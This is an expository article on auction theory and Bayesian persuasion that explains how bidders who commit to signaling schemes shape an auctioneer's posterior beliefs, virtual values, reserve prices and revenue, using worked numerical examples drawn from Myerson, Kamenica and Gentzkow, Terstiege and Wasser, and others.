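# Bidders who commit to signaling schemes in auctions and mechanism design

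## What is a signaling scheme, and what does a bidder commit to?

In auction theory, a signaling scheme is a publicly known rule that turns what a bidder knows into a random signal. The auctioneer sees this signal before she decides who gets the item and at what price. A bidder who commits to a scheme can no longer decide case by case what to tell her, but he can influence what she believes about him and therefore the terms she offers. The subject combines mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people with private information, and Bayesian persuasion, the study of how one party can change another's choices by controlling what she learns.

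Bidders try to influence auctions beforehand. Terstiege and Wasser give several examples in *Competitive Information Disclosure to an Auctioneer*. Governments consult prospective bidders before they auction radio spectrum, and the consultation often determines the reserve price, the lowest price at which the government will sell. In takeover auctions, buyers first submit nonbinding bids, which the seller may use to draw up a short list. Wu, Badanidiyuru and Xu (2021) start from online advertising in *Auctioning with Strategically Reticent Bidders*. An advertiser decides which records of users' behaviour on its website to share with the platform that auctions the advertising space, and how detailed to make them.

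### The auction

In the basic model, an auctioneer sells one item to one or more bidders. The item is worth nothing to her if she keeps it. Each bidder has a value for the item, the most he would pay for it. He learns his own value privately, and it reveals nothing about the other bidders' values. Everyone knows the probability distribution of each bidder's value, called the prior. The auctioneer chooses a mechanism to maximize her expected revenue. The mechanism consists of an allocation rule and a payment rule, which use the bidders' reports to determine who gets the item and what each bidder pays. A bidder with value v who wins and pays p gains v − p.

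If the seller knew a bidder's value, she could charge him all of it. Since she doesn't, any price she sets may be too high, so that he walks away, or too low, so that he keeps the difference. Economists call the profit he keeps because of her ignorance his information rent. Her price therefore depends on her beliefs about his value, and the standard theory summarizes this dependence in a number called the bidder's virtual value. A bidder who can change her beliefs can thus change the price.

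Take a bidder whose value is either 1 or 4, with equal chance. This bidder will serve as the running example.

### From the rule to the belief

The state is whatever the signal is about. For now, let it be the bidder's own value. A signaling scheme then consists of a set of possible signals and, for every value v and every signal s, a probability π(s | v) that the bidder sends s when his value is v. For each v, the probabilities add up to one. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a review of the field, lists some names that other papers use for this object: signal, signal structure, information structure, experiment, and data-generating process. In older auction theory, "signal" often means the private information a bidder starts with, but here it always means what he sends.

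In the running example, the bidder uses two signals, "high" and "pooled". If his value is 1, he always sends "pooled". If it is 4, he sends "high" with probability 2/3 and "pooled" with probability 1/3.

The auctioneer knows this rule and sees which signal comes out. She then revises her prior by Bayes' rule. Writing μ₀(v) for the prior probability of value v, her posterior after signal s is

$$\mu_s(v) = \frac{\pi(s \mid v)\,\mu_0(v)}{P(s)}, \qquad P(s) = \sum_{v'} \pi(s \mid v')\,\mu_0(v').$$

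The numerator is the chance that the value is v and the signal is s. The denominator P(s) is the chance of seeing s. The arithmetic for the running example fits in a small table.

| | "pooled" | "high" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is 1 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 0 = 0 | 1/2 |
| Value is 4 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the signal | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Posterior chance that the value is 1 | (1/2) ÷ (2/3) = 3/4 | 0 | |

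So "pooled" arrives two times in three, and when it does, the auctioneer raises her probability that the value is 1 from 50% to 75%. The bidder achieves this without making a false statement. She knows that "pooled" sometimes comes from a bidder with value 4, and the 75% already accounts for that. The two signals could be called "red" and "blue" and the posteriors would be the same, because a signal's meaning comes entirely from the rule that generates it.

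A scheme need not involve chance. In *Buyer Signaling Games in Auctions*, Shen, Tang and Zeng (2019) consider a buyer whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a public test that reveals only whether it is below or above one half. After the signal "low", the seller believes the value is uniformly distributed on the lower half, and after "high", on the upper half. At the extremes, a bidder can send the same signal whatever his value, so that the seller's posterior always equals her prior, or a different signal for each value, so that she learns his value exactly.

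### Choosing beliefs instead of signals

Multiply each posterior by the chance of the signal that produces it, add up over the signals, and the prior comes back:

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\mu_s(v) = \sum_s \pi(s \mid v)\,\mu_0(v) = \mu_0(v).$$

The first step is Bayes' rule with the denominator cleared. The second holds because the signal probabilities at each value sum to one. Economists call a collection of posteriors with this property Bayes plausible. In the example, 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2, which is the prior.

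Our bidder might like the auctioneer to always think it 75% likely that his value is 1, but no scheme can do that, since her beliefs must average 50% across signals. If one signal raises her belief, another has to lower it. Once he has chosen 3/4 and 0 as the two posteriors, he can't choose how often each occurs. The probability q of the first must satisfy q × 3/4 = 1/2, so q is 2/3.

What makes the idea so useful is that nothing else constrains him. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the founding paper of that literature, proved that for every Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors there is a scheme that produces it, and the proof contains the recipe. Suppose the bidder wants posterior μ_s to arise with probability P(s). Give it a signal s of its own, and set

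$$\pi(s \mid v) = \frac{\mu_s(v)\,P(s)}{\mu_0(v)}.$$

Substituting the running example's posteriors into the formula recovers the original rule. The bidder sends "pooled" with probability (3/4 × 2/3) ÷ 1/2 = 1 when the value is 1, and with probability (1/4 × 2/3) ÷ 1/2 = 1/3 when it is 4.

A bidder can thus skip the signals and choose the beliefs directly. Terstiege and Wasser define a scheme as a probability distribution over posteriors whose average is the prior. Shen and colleagues call it a "decomposition": the bidder splits his prior into several weighted distributions that add up to it. The example's 3/4 comes from Terstiege and Wasser's solution for a lone bidder with two possible values. At that belief, a seller facing only him would do equally well by asking for 1 or for 4.

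With several bidders, each one decomposes only the prior over his own value. The auctioneer forms one posterior per bidder, and because values are independent, one bidder's signal does not change her beliefs about another's value.

### The bidder's value, or something else he knows

That last point depends on what the state is, and papers define it differently. For Terstiege and Wasser, as for Shen and colleagues, the state is the bidder's own value. Wu and colleagues split a bidder's private knowledge into two parts. The first is his type, which he reports to the auctioneer and can lie about. The second is information about a separate state, which he can reveal in full, in part or not at all, but cannot falsify. His value for the item depends on both his type and the state. In an advertising auction, the type might be what a sale is worth to the advertiser, and the state whether a particular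 web user is inclined to buy. Advertisers commonly share only monthly totals, but faking a user's browsing records is difficult and may be illegal.

Two advertisers' information about the same user probably overlaps, so Wu and colleagues let the states of different bidders be correlated. The auctioneer can then use what one bidder reveals to improve her estimate of another's value. A bidder in their model may also see only evidence about the state, such as browsing behaviour that predicts a purchase, and he can reveal no more than that evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this limit by defining the state as the result of the most informative investigation the sender could carry out, so full revelation is always possible.

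### What commitment adds

A bidder who commits to a signaling scheme commits to all of its probabilities, including those he will later regret. In Terstiege and Wasser's model, he commits before he knows his own value. After he learns it, a signal is sent according to the probabilities the scheme assigns to that value.

The running example shows why commitment matters. Suppose the bidder could see his value before choosing what to send. With a value of 4 he would never send "high", since an auctioneer who is sure of the 4 can ask him for all of it. He would send "pooled" whatever his value. The auctioneer would foresee this, so her posterior after "pooled" would be 1/2, as it was before the signal, and the scheme would achieve nothing. If he instead commits to sending "high" in two out of three cases where his value is 4, she has reason to think, on seeing "pooled", that his value is probably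 1.

Kamenica's example of school grades helps explain how someone could commit to a disclosure rule before knowing the facts. A school may know each student's exact ability, perhaps even before it sets its grading policy. It can still be treated as committing in advance if it has many students and employers know how it turns ability into grades. Coarse grades then hide a student's exact ability, as the signal "pooled" hides a bidder's exact value. The closest equivalent in auctions is a bidder who is not anonymous and repeatedly takes part in similar auctions. Terstiege and Wasser justify the commitment assumption with such bidders in mind.

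A bidder commits to a signaling scheme before he knows his value, but he chooses an ordinary bid afterwards. He then picks whichever bid is best for him, so the mechanism has to give him a reason to be honest. Terstiege and Wasser accept that bidders behave this way once the auction is under way, but argue that they gain from committing beforehand and therefore have reason to look for ways to commit. Cheap talk is a message that nobody can check, that does not directly affect the sender's payoff, and that he may choose freely whatever he knows, as when a bidder tells the auctioneer that he isn't very keen. With provable disclosure, a bidder can show documents but cannot forge them. He must tell the truth, though not all of it, and he decides what to hold back after he has seen what the documents contain.

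Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, put these cases into a single framework that varies how far the sender can commit and whether the receiver can verify his messages. In their theory, commitment increases the information conveyed when messages are unverifiable and reduces it when they are verifiable. The reduction makes sense because a sender who can prove things but cannot commit comes under suspicion whenever he stays silent, while one who has committed in advance to staying silent some of the time does not.

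A bidder's commitment also has to cover any experiments he runs in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can then run others in private and show only the results he likes. The sender does worse in every equilibrium than under full commitment if the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and if the sender would be tempted to disclose selectively after his ideal experiment.

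### When one scheme is more informative than another

Many questions about bidders concern whether they reveal more in one situation than in another, so we need a way to rank schemes. The standard ranking goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. Scheme A is more informative than scheme B if someone who has A's signal could produce B's by adding noise, without knowing anything more about the state. For example, full disclosure is more informative than the running example's scheme, because someone with the fully revealing signal could reproduce that scheme by always relabeling "the value is 1" as "pooled" and relabeling "the value is 4" as "pooled" one time in three.

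Blackwell's theorem gives an equivalent test in terms of beliefs. A is more informative than B exactly when, for every convex function u of the belief,

$$E_A[u(\mu)] \ \geq\ E_B[u(\mu)].$$

A convex function is one whose graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. One example is x², where x is the auctioneer's posterior probability that the value is 1. If the bidder reveals nothing, x is always 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/4. Under the running scheme, x is 3/4 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, so the average is 2/3 × 9/16 = 3/8. Under full disclosure, x is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is 1/2.

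Adding noise to a signal can never raise the average of a convex function of the posterior belief. Someone who sees only the noisy signal holds a belief equal to the average of the beliefs she might have held with the cleaner one, and a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951) proved this direction in general but the converse only for two states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell 1953) credited Sherman and Stein with extending the equivalence to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removed that restriction too. With two states, the more informative scheme spreads the posteriors further apart on the line from 0 to 1 while keeping their average fixed, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains.

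The ranking leaves many pairs of schemes unordered. In the reverse of the running example, the bidder always sends "pooled" at value 4 and reveals a value of 1 two times in three. The posterior chance x that his value is 1 is then either 1 or 1/4. The average of x² is 3/8 under both schemes. A convex function that is zero up to 3/4 and positive above it has a higher average under the reversed scheme, but one that is positive below 1/4 and zero above it has a higher average under the original. Neither scheme can therefore be produced by adding noise to the other.

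The theorem matters for auctions because the auctioneer's best expected revenue is a convex function of her belief. With a single buyer, expected revenue at any fixed price is linear in the probabilities. Choosing the best price at each belief gives the maximum of these linear functions, which is convex. An auctioneer who always reacts optimally therefore cannot lose, on average, from a more informative scheme. Shen and colleagues prove a version for several buyers, showing that her expected revenue with the signals is at least her revenue under the prior alone, provided the posteriors are regular, meaning that virtual values rise with values. The bidder has no such guarantee because his expected surplus need not be convex in her belief, so finding his best scheme takes work.

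### Who moves first

The auctioneer may fix the rules of the auction before or after the bidders commit to their schemes, and the order changes the problem considerably.

When schemes come first, the bidders commit to them, the signals go out, and the auctioneer then designs the auction that earns her the most given her posteriors. Terstiege and Wasser use this order, and so do Shen and colleagues. It fits a consultation held before anyone has written the auction rules. The auctioneer can commit to an auction only after she has seen the signals. Terstiege and Wasser point out that she could take the entire surplus if she could commit earlier to hold the auction only for bidders who reveal their values completely. Without that commitment the threat is not credible, because once she has received a pooled signal, refusing to sell would only lose her money.

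An auctioneer who sets the rules first can make that kind of threat credible. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023), which has a single sender and receiver and no auction, the receiver publicly commits to a decision rule, and the sender observes it before committing to a scheme. The rule may depend on the sender's scheme as well as on the resulting posterior. With such a rule, an auctioneer can treat two bidders differently even though she holds the same belief about both, if one of them used a vaguer scheme. Gao and Luo (2023), in *Robust Information Acquisition Design*, use the same order for a government auction, where bidders decide what to learn and reveal after the government announces its mechanism. Wu and colleagues' advertisers also decide what data to share after the rules are set.

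*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) compares the two orders for several senders, each of whom sees a different part of the state. In one game, the receiver takes her best action at every posterior, as the auctioneer does when schemes come first. In the other, she commits to a policy before the senders choose their schemes, and that policy may require actions she would not choose after seeing the signals.

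Blackwell's theorem applies differently depending on whether the bidder commits to a scheme before or after the auctioneer sets the rules. If he commits first, the auctioneer's revenue is convex in her belief, whether or not his payoff is. If she sets the rules first, she can try to choose rules that make his expected payoff convex in the belief his signal creates. If she succeeds, revealing everything is optimal for him.

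## How does the auctioneer turn signals into an allocation and a payment?

When the bidders commit to their schemes first, the auctioneer has to find the best auction given her posteriors. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) solves this problem for a seller who has only a prior, and the same solution applies when the posteriors replace the priors.

After seeing the signal, the auctioneer still has to ask the bidder for his value. In the running example, a bidder whose signal is "pooled" knows whether his value is 1 or 4, but she does not. The signal affects the allocation and payment she attaches to each answer. By the revelation principle, she loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which bidders report truthfully. She could replace any other game by asking each bidder for his value and playing the strategy he would have chosen. He would gain nothing by lying, because she would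 then play a strategy he could have chosen himself but didn't.

### What an honest answer costs her

For one bidder, let v₁ < v₂ < ⋯ be the values that the posterior leaves possible. Let pₖ be the posterior probability that his value is vₖ, and Sₖ the posterior probability that it is above vₖ. Let qₖ be his chance of winning if he reports vₖ, averaged over his rivals' possible reports, and Uₖ his expected profit if vₖ is his true value.

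A bidder with value vₖ₊₁ can always report vₖ. He then wins with chance qₖ, pays what a bidder with value vₖ would pay, and enjoys the item more by the difference between the two values. To keep him honest, the auctioneer must leave him at least that much:

$$U_{k+1} \ \geq\ U_k + (v_{k+1}-v_k)\,q_k.$$

She has no reason to leave him more, so in the best auction the two sides are equal and the bidder with the lowest value earns nothing. Each step up the list then adds (vₖ₊₁ − vₖ)qₖ to the profit of every bidder above vₖ, and the chance that he is above it is Sₖ. His expected profit before he learns his value is therefore

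$$\sum_k S_k\,(v_{k+1}-v_k)\,q_k .$$

The virtual value spreads this cost over the bidders who cause it. Selling more often to a bidder with value vₖ brings in up to vₖ from him, but it obliges the auctioneer to give a discount to everyone above him. Subtracting the discount gives

$$\varphi(v_k) = v_k - \frac{S_k}{p_k}\,(v_{k+1}-v_k),$$

and at the highest possible value, where nobody is left above, φ is the value itself. If the posterior has a density f and cumulative distribution F, the formula becomes

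$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}.$$

If a bidder's value is either 1 or 4, and x is the posterior probability that it is 1, then the virtual value at 1 is 1 − 3(1 − x)/x, or 4 − 3/x. It is −2 at the prior, where x is 1/2, and zero after the signal "pooled", which raises x to 3/4.

With this definition, the expected profit above becomes

$$\text{expected profit} = \sum_k p_k\,q_k\,\big(v_k-\varphi(v_k)\big).$$

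A bidder's expected profit equals the expected difference between his value and his virtual value, counted only when he wins. This identity holds on average across his values, but not for each value separately. In the two-value case, it assigns all the profit to value 1, where v − φ is positive, although only a bidder with value 4 ever earns a profit.

### Who wins and what he pays

A bidder who wins creates surplus equal to his value, and his virtual value is the part left for the auctioneer after his profit. Her expected revenue is therefore the expected virtual value of whoever gets the item. She maximizes it by giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value if that is positive, and by keeping the item if all virtual values are negative. If the highest is zero, she is indifferent between the two.

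The winner pays the lowest value he could have reported and still won. His report decides whether he wins but doesn't affect the price, so he gains nothing by underreporting his value. Elkind's *Designing And Learning Optimal Finite Support Auctions* works out the same rules for bidders with finitely many possible values, whereas Myerson assumed continuous distributions.

If all the posteriors are the same and virtual values rise with values, the best auction is a Vickrey auction with a reserve price. In Myerson's example, values are uniform between 0 and 100, so the virtual value φ(v) = 2v − 100 reaches zero at 50, which is the reserve price. With a single bidder, the item goes unsold half the time. The auctioneer accepts this because the threat of not selling lets her charge 50 the rest of the time, for an average revenue of 25.

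Virtual values sometimes fall as values rise. In Terstiege and Wasser's example, a bidder's value is 1, 5, 6 or 15 with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the corresponding virtual values are −15, 4, −3 and 15. The virtual value at 6 is low because selling at a price of 6 means giving up 9 from a bidder who would pay 15. If the auctioneer ranked bidders by these numbers, a bidder with value 6 would do better to report 5. She must therefore treat the two values alike, so she replaces both virtual values with their probability-weighted average, (0.4 × 4 − 0.2 × 3) ÷ 0.6, or 5/3. This step is called ironing. In general, she plots the running total of pₖφ(vₖ) against cumulative probability, draws the highest convex curve that stays on or below the points, and uses its slopes as the ironed virtual values. Terstiege and Wasser prove that the profit identity still holds when these replace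 the raw ones.

Signals make ironing more common, because a posterior can have lumps of probability even when the prior is smooth. In *Randomly Wrong Signals*, Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki (2025) study a seller whose machine-learning system predicts each buyer's value. The buyers do not choose the predictions, but the seller faces the same problem after seeing one as if they had. In the paper's main benchmark, a prediction is either exactly right or a random draw from the prior, so the posterior has a lump of probability at the predicted value. The virtual value equals the value at the lump but drops just above it, so the auctioneer has to iron.

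### The signal sets the reserve and the handicap

In Shen and colleagues' example, the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and a test shows whether it is high (above 1/2) or low. Without the test, the seller would ask for 1/2. After "low", the virtual value is 2v − 1/2 and the price falls to 1/4. After "high", it is 2v − 1 and the price stays at 1/2. The seller gains 1/16 on average from the test. The buyer gains 1/32, because he now also buys at values between 1/4 and 1/2. His value falls in that range a quarter of the time, and his surplus is then 1/8 on average. Shen and colleagues put his gain at 1/16, which is twice the correct figure.

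When two such bidders compete, the auctioneer also uses their test results to rank them. A "low" bidder with value 0.45 has a virtual value of 0.4, while a "high" bidder with value 0.6 has a virtual value of 0.2. The "high" bidder therefore loses despite valuing the item more, and would need a value above 0.7 to win. The "low" bidder pays 0.35, the value at which his virtual value would equal the "high" bidder's 0.2. Myerson found the same handicap for bidders whose values have different upper bounds. The auctioneer discriminates against the bidder whose value could be higher, to discourage him from understating a value close to his maximum.

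Changing one belief can change the whole form of the sale. *The Limits of an Information Intermediary in Auction Design* (Alijani, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) lists the cases for two bidders with two values each. For example, suppose the first bidder's value is 6 or 10 and the second's is 2 or 4, and the auctioneer believes throughout that the second bidder's value is 4 with probability 1/3. The second bidder's virtual value at 2 is then 1.

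- If she gives the first bidder's 10 a probability of 1/5, his virtual value at 6 is 5. That beats anything the second can offer, so she simply sells to the first at 6.
- At 1/2, it is 2. The first bidder pays 6 if his rival reports 2. If his rival reports 4, the first has to pay 10, and if he won't, the item goes to the rival for 4.
- At 3/5, it is 0. She asks the first bidder for 10, and if he refuses, she sells to the second for 2.

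Even if the first bidder's value is 10 in all three cases, his payment for the item depends on what the auctioneer believed before the bidder reported anything.

### Two bidders with values 1 and 4

Suppose each of two bidders has value 1 or 4, and after seeing their signals the auctioneer is 90% sure that the first bidder's value is 1 and 80% sure that the second's is. If their values are 1, their virtual values are 4 − 3/0.9 = 2/3 for the first bidder and 4 − 3/0.8 = 1/4 for the second. A bidder with value 4 has a virtual value of 4 in either case.

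| First bidder's value | Second bidder's value | Chance | Virtual values | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 2/3 and 1/4 | First | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.08 | 4 and 1/4 | First | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.18 | 2/3 and 4 | Second | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 4 and 4 | Second, by tie-break | 4 |

The auctioneer can run this auction without collecting reports by offering the item to the second bidder at 4 and, if he refuses, selling it to the first at 1. The first bidder profits only when his value is 4 and his rival's is 1, so his expected profit is 0.8 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.24. The profit identity gives the same number, since his value is 1 with probability 0.9, he then wins with probability 0.8, and the gap between his value and virtual value is 1/3. The second bidder's expected profit is zero because he either loses or pays his full value.

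Her revenue is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. Approaching the bidders in the opposite order would bring in 1.3, and asking both for 4 would bring in 1.12. She gives the discount to the first bidder because he is less likely to have the high value, so it costs her less.

### Rent against winning

A bidder's scheme can influence both his chance of winning and the gap between his value and his virtual value, which are factors in the profit identity. More disclosure tends to move them in opposite directions.

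Terstiege and Wasser make this precise by having the bidder disclose a little more. He picks a cutoff and adds a signal that, with some probability, reveals that his value is above it. If the signal doesn't arrive, the auctioneer puts less weight on values above the cutoff than before. Virtual values above the cutoff stay the same either way, because all the probabilities there change by the same factor and the formula depends only on their ratios. Virtual values at or below the cutoff rise when the signal doesn't arrive, because the bidder is now less likely to have a high value at which she would owe him a discount. The bidder wins more often with his lower values and keeps less when he wins.

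In the two-value example, suppose the auctioneer believes the second bidder's value is 1 with probability 0.8, and let x be the same probability for the first bidder. If x is below 0.8, the first bidder faces a price of 4 and earns nothing. If x is above 0.8, he gets the low price whenever his rival refuses, and his expected profit is 0.8 × 3 × (1 − x). It therefore jumps from zero to nearly 0.48 as x passes 0.8, then falls steadily to zero as x approaches 1.

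The same kind of disclosure can therefore help or hurt. Suppose he starts from x = 0.7 and adds a signal that reveals some of his 4s and otherwise raises x to 0.9. By Bayes plausibility, x rises to 0.9 with probability 7/9, so his expected profit rises from 0 to 7/9 × 0.24, about 0.19. If he starts from x = 0.85, he already has the low price and expects a profit of 0.36, and raising x to 0.9 in the same way cuts that to about 0.23. His best signal depends on the virtual values he expects to face. Those depend on his rivals' signals, which they choose at the same time, so the bidders' disclosure choices have to be analyzed as an equilibrium.

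### Virtual values cannot fall on average

A bidder who was sure to win would like a low virtual value, since he would keep more. Shen and colleagues prove a limit on this. For any scheme and any value v, average the posterior virtual values over the signals that a bidder with value v sends. The result is at least his virtual value under the prior:

$$\sum_s \pi(s\mid v)\,\varphi(v\mid s)\ \geq\ \varphi(v).$$

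The proof takes a few lines. By Bayes' rule, π(s | v) is P(s) f(v | s) ÷ f(v). Multiply the left side by f(v) and insert the formula for the virtual value:

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\big[\,v f(v\mid s) - (1-F(v\mid s))\,\big],$$

where the sum runs over the signals that can occur at v. The first terms add up to v f(v), because the posteriors average back to the prior. If the second terms ran over all signals, they would add up to 1 − F(v) for the same reason. They run over only some of them, so they add up to at most that. The whole expression is then at least v f(v) − (1 − F(v)), which is f(v)φ(v). Dividing by f(v) finishes the argument.

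The inequality is strict when some signal rules out v but leaves higher values possible. In the high/low test, a buyer with value 0.4 has a virtual value of −0.2 under the prior and 0.3 after "low", because "low" rules out the upper half of the distribution. A buyer with value 0.6 has a virtual value of 0.2 both under the prior and after "high".

With finitely many values, the proof needs the extra condition that no signal rules out a value while leaving possible both a lower one that it is compared with and a higher one. Suppose the value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. A bidder with value 3 sends "a", one with value 2 sends "b", and one with value 1 sends each with probability 1/2. The prior virtual value at 1 is −1. After "b" it is still −1, but after "a" the next possible value is 3, so the discount doubles and the virtual value is −3. The average is −2, below the prior virtual value.

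### Why the auctioneer cannot lose

Shen and colleagues get their revenue result from the averaging inequality. At each combination of values, the auctioneer collects the highest virtual value, or zero if all are negative. The average of these maximums is at least the maximum of the average virtual values, and each bidder's average is at least their prior virtual value. The argument works for posteriors that need no ironing.

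Alijani and colleagues and Terstiege and Wasser both use a simpler argument that covers the remaining cases, including the coin-toss example. In the auction that was best under the priors, with the payment rule described above, truthful reporting is each bidder's best choice whatever the others' values are, and no winner pays more than his value. Neither fact depends on anyone's beliefs, so the auction remains incentive compatible and individually rational after every signal. If the auctioneer ignored the signals and ran this auction every time, she would earn her old revenue on average, because the posteriors average to the priors. The auction she chooses at each posterior earns at least as much.

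The argument would fail for a first-price auction, in which the winner pays his own bid. Bidders there base their bids on what they believe about their rivals, so a signal about one bidder would change how the others bid.

The seller's guarantee holds on average, not after every signal. After "low" in the high/low test, she expects to earn 1/8, half of what she expected before the test. Signals may also leave her average revenue unchanged. In the running example with the lone bidder, she earns 2 without signals and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 with them. She gains when signals lead to a posterior at which the old auction is no longer optimal. If both bidders had started from a prior of 1/2, the old auction would have asked both for 4. At beliefs of 0.9 and 0.8, that auction earns 1.12, while she can now earn 1.6.

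### Secret signals and correlated values

The analysis so far assumes that everyone sees every signal. Terstiege and Wasser show that the auctioneer does no better if only she and the bidder who sends a signal see it. The same auctions remain optimal, because the rent she must leave a bidder depends on what she believes about him, and he knows what she believes.

Lobel and colleagues find that a seller could extract the full surplus if she could keep her predictions about buyers secret from them. They regard the mechanisms that do this as not credible because the payments would depend on signals that nobody else can check, so they require the seller to publish her predictions.

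Myerson had shown how a seller can exploit this sort of correlation when it is between the bidders' values. Suppose two bidders each have value 10 or 100, and each thinks it twice as likely that the other's value matches his own as that it differs. The seller sells the item to a bidder with the highest reported value, at that price, and attaches a side bet to any report of 10. The bidder pays 30 if his rival reports 100 and receives 15 if his rival reports 10. A bidder whose value is 10 breaks even on the bet on average. A bidder whose value is 100 but who reports 10 loses 15 on average, which exactly cancels his expected gain from the chance to buy the item for 10. The seller therefore takes the entire expected surplus, 70.

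Bidders who each disclose only their own independent value do not expose themselves to such bets. Alijani and colleagues point out that an intermediary who knew everyone's values could expose them by accident, because one public signal about several bidders can make their values correlated in the posterior. With two bidders and two values each, any such correlation lets the seller take the entire surplus. Signals that change a bidder's own estimate of the item's worth raise a separate problem, because the auction that was best under the priors was designed for different values.

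## Which scheme is best for a single buyer facing one seller?

With one buyer, the revenue-maximising auction is a take-it-or-leave-it price, so a signaling scheme helps the buyer only if it gets the seller to lower her price. In the running example, his value is 1 or 4 with equal chance. Without a signal, the seller can charge 1 and always sell, or charge 4 and sell half the time. She charges 4 and earns 2 on average. The buyer never profits, because he doesn't buy when his value is 1 and pays his full value when it is 4.

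Under the scheme with the signals "high" and "pooled", the seller still asks for 4 after "high". After "pooled", she is 75% sure that the buyer's value is 1, and she asks for 1. He then buys whatever his value is and keeps 3 if it is 4, so he expects 1/4 × 3 = 3/4. The signal is "pooled" two-thirds of the time, so his expected profit before any signal is 1/2. The seller still earns 2 on average. The buyer's gain comes from the sales at value 1 that she used to forgo, which add a surplus of 1 half the time, all of which goes to him.

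### Keeping the seller just indifferent

Let x be the seller's posterior probability that the buyer's value is 1 rather than 4. A price of 1 earns her 1 and a price of 4 earns her 4(1 − x) in expectation, so she switches from the high price to the low one at x = 3/4. The buyer does best to hide as many of his 4s behind the signal "pooled" as he can without pushing x below 3/4. Hiding more would raise the price to 4 and leave him no profit, and hiding fewer would reduce his profit. At x = 0.9, for example, "pooled" arrives with probability 5/9, and his expected profit is 0.3 when it does and 1/6 overall.

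At exactly 3/4 the seller is indifferent between the low price and a price of 4, and the solution assumes she chooses the low price. This assumption matters little, because the buyer can aim for x = 0.76 instead. The seller then strictly prefers the low price, and the buyer's expected profit falls only from 0.5 to 0.47.

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems with a graph, which here plots the buyer's expected profit against x. Profit is zero up to x = 3/4, jumps to 3/4 there, and then falls in a straight line to zero at x = 1. A scheme with two signals picks two points on this graph. By Bayes plausibility, its average outcome lies on the line joining them, directly above the prior. The best outcome any scheme can reach is therefore the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. Economists call constructing this curve concavification. Here the curve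 runs straight from (0, 0) to (3/4, 3/4) and then follows the graph down to (1, 0). Its height at the prior of 1/2 is 1/2, which is the buyer's profit under the running scheme. For priors of 3/4 or more, the curve and the graph coincide, and he should reveal nothing.

The seller gains nothing because her revenue falls in a straight line from 4 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 3/4, so her average revenue over the two ends equals what she earns at the prior.

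### Every outcome within three bounds

Three limits hold for any scheme. The buyer's profit u can't be negative, since he can refuse to buy. The seller's revenue π can't fall below π\*, what she earns without signals, since she can ignore them. The sum of u and π can't exceed w\*, the buyer's expected value. These limits enclose a triangle on a graph of π against u. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris 2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2015) proved that each point in the triangle can be achieved by some scheme. In the running example, the corners are at revenue 2 and profit 0, revenue 2 and profit 1/2, and revenue 2.5 and profit 0.

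Their proof relies on beliefs that leave the seller indifferent among many prices. Suppose the buyer's value is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. Without signals, the seller charges 3 and earns 9/5, the buyer's profit is 3/5, and a surplus of 3/5 is lost. The beliefs at which 3 is an optimal price form a convex set with flat sides, so every belief in the set, including the prior, is a weighted average of its corners.

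At a corner, for each value other than 3, either the belief rules it out or asking for it earns as much as asking for 3, but not both. If the belief rules out a value, a seller asking for that value could earn more by raising the price a little, because no sale would be lost. So the seller is indifferent among asking for any of the values that remain possible. If w is the lowest of them, asking for w always makes a sale and earns w. Every other remaining value p must also earn w as a price, so the chance that the buyer's value is at least p is w/p.

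Bergemann and colleagues split the prior into corners by putting as much probability as possible on the corner belief that includes all the values, until one value has no probability left. They then repeat this with the remaining values.

| Values still possible | Posterior probabilities | Chance of the signal | Lowest optimal price | Highest optimal price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 30/60, 10/60, 5/60, 3/60, 12/60 | 2/5 | 1 | 5 |
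| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10/30, 5/30, 3/30, 12/30 | 3/10 | 2 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2/6, 1/6, 3/6 | 1/10 | 2 | 4 |
| 3, 4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 2/15 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/15 | 3 | 3 |

Since 3 is optimal after every signal, the seller earns 9/5 on average whichever optimal price she picks. If she always picks the lowest, the buyer always buys and his profit is 3 − 9/5 = 6/5, twice what he had without signals. If she always picks the highest, he buys only when the price equals his value, and his profit is zero. The same scheme thus yields two corners of the triangle, depending on which optimal price she chooses. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) describes the problem at this stage as one of tie-breaking. Full disclosure yields the third corner. The buyer and seller can reach any other point in the triangle by choosing at random among the three arrangements with the right odds.

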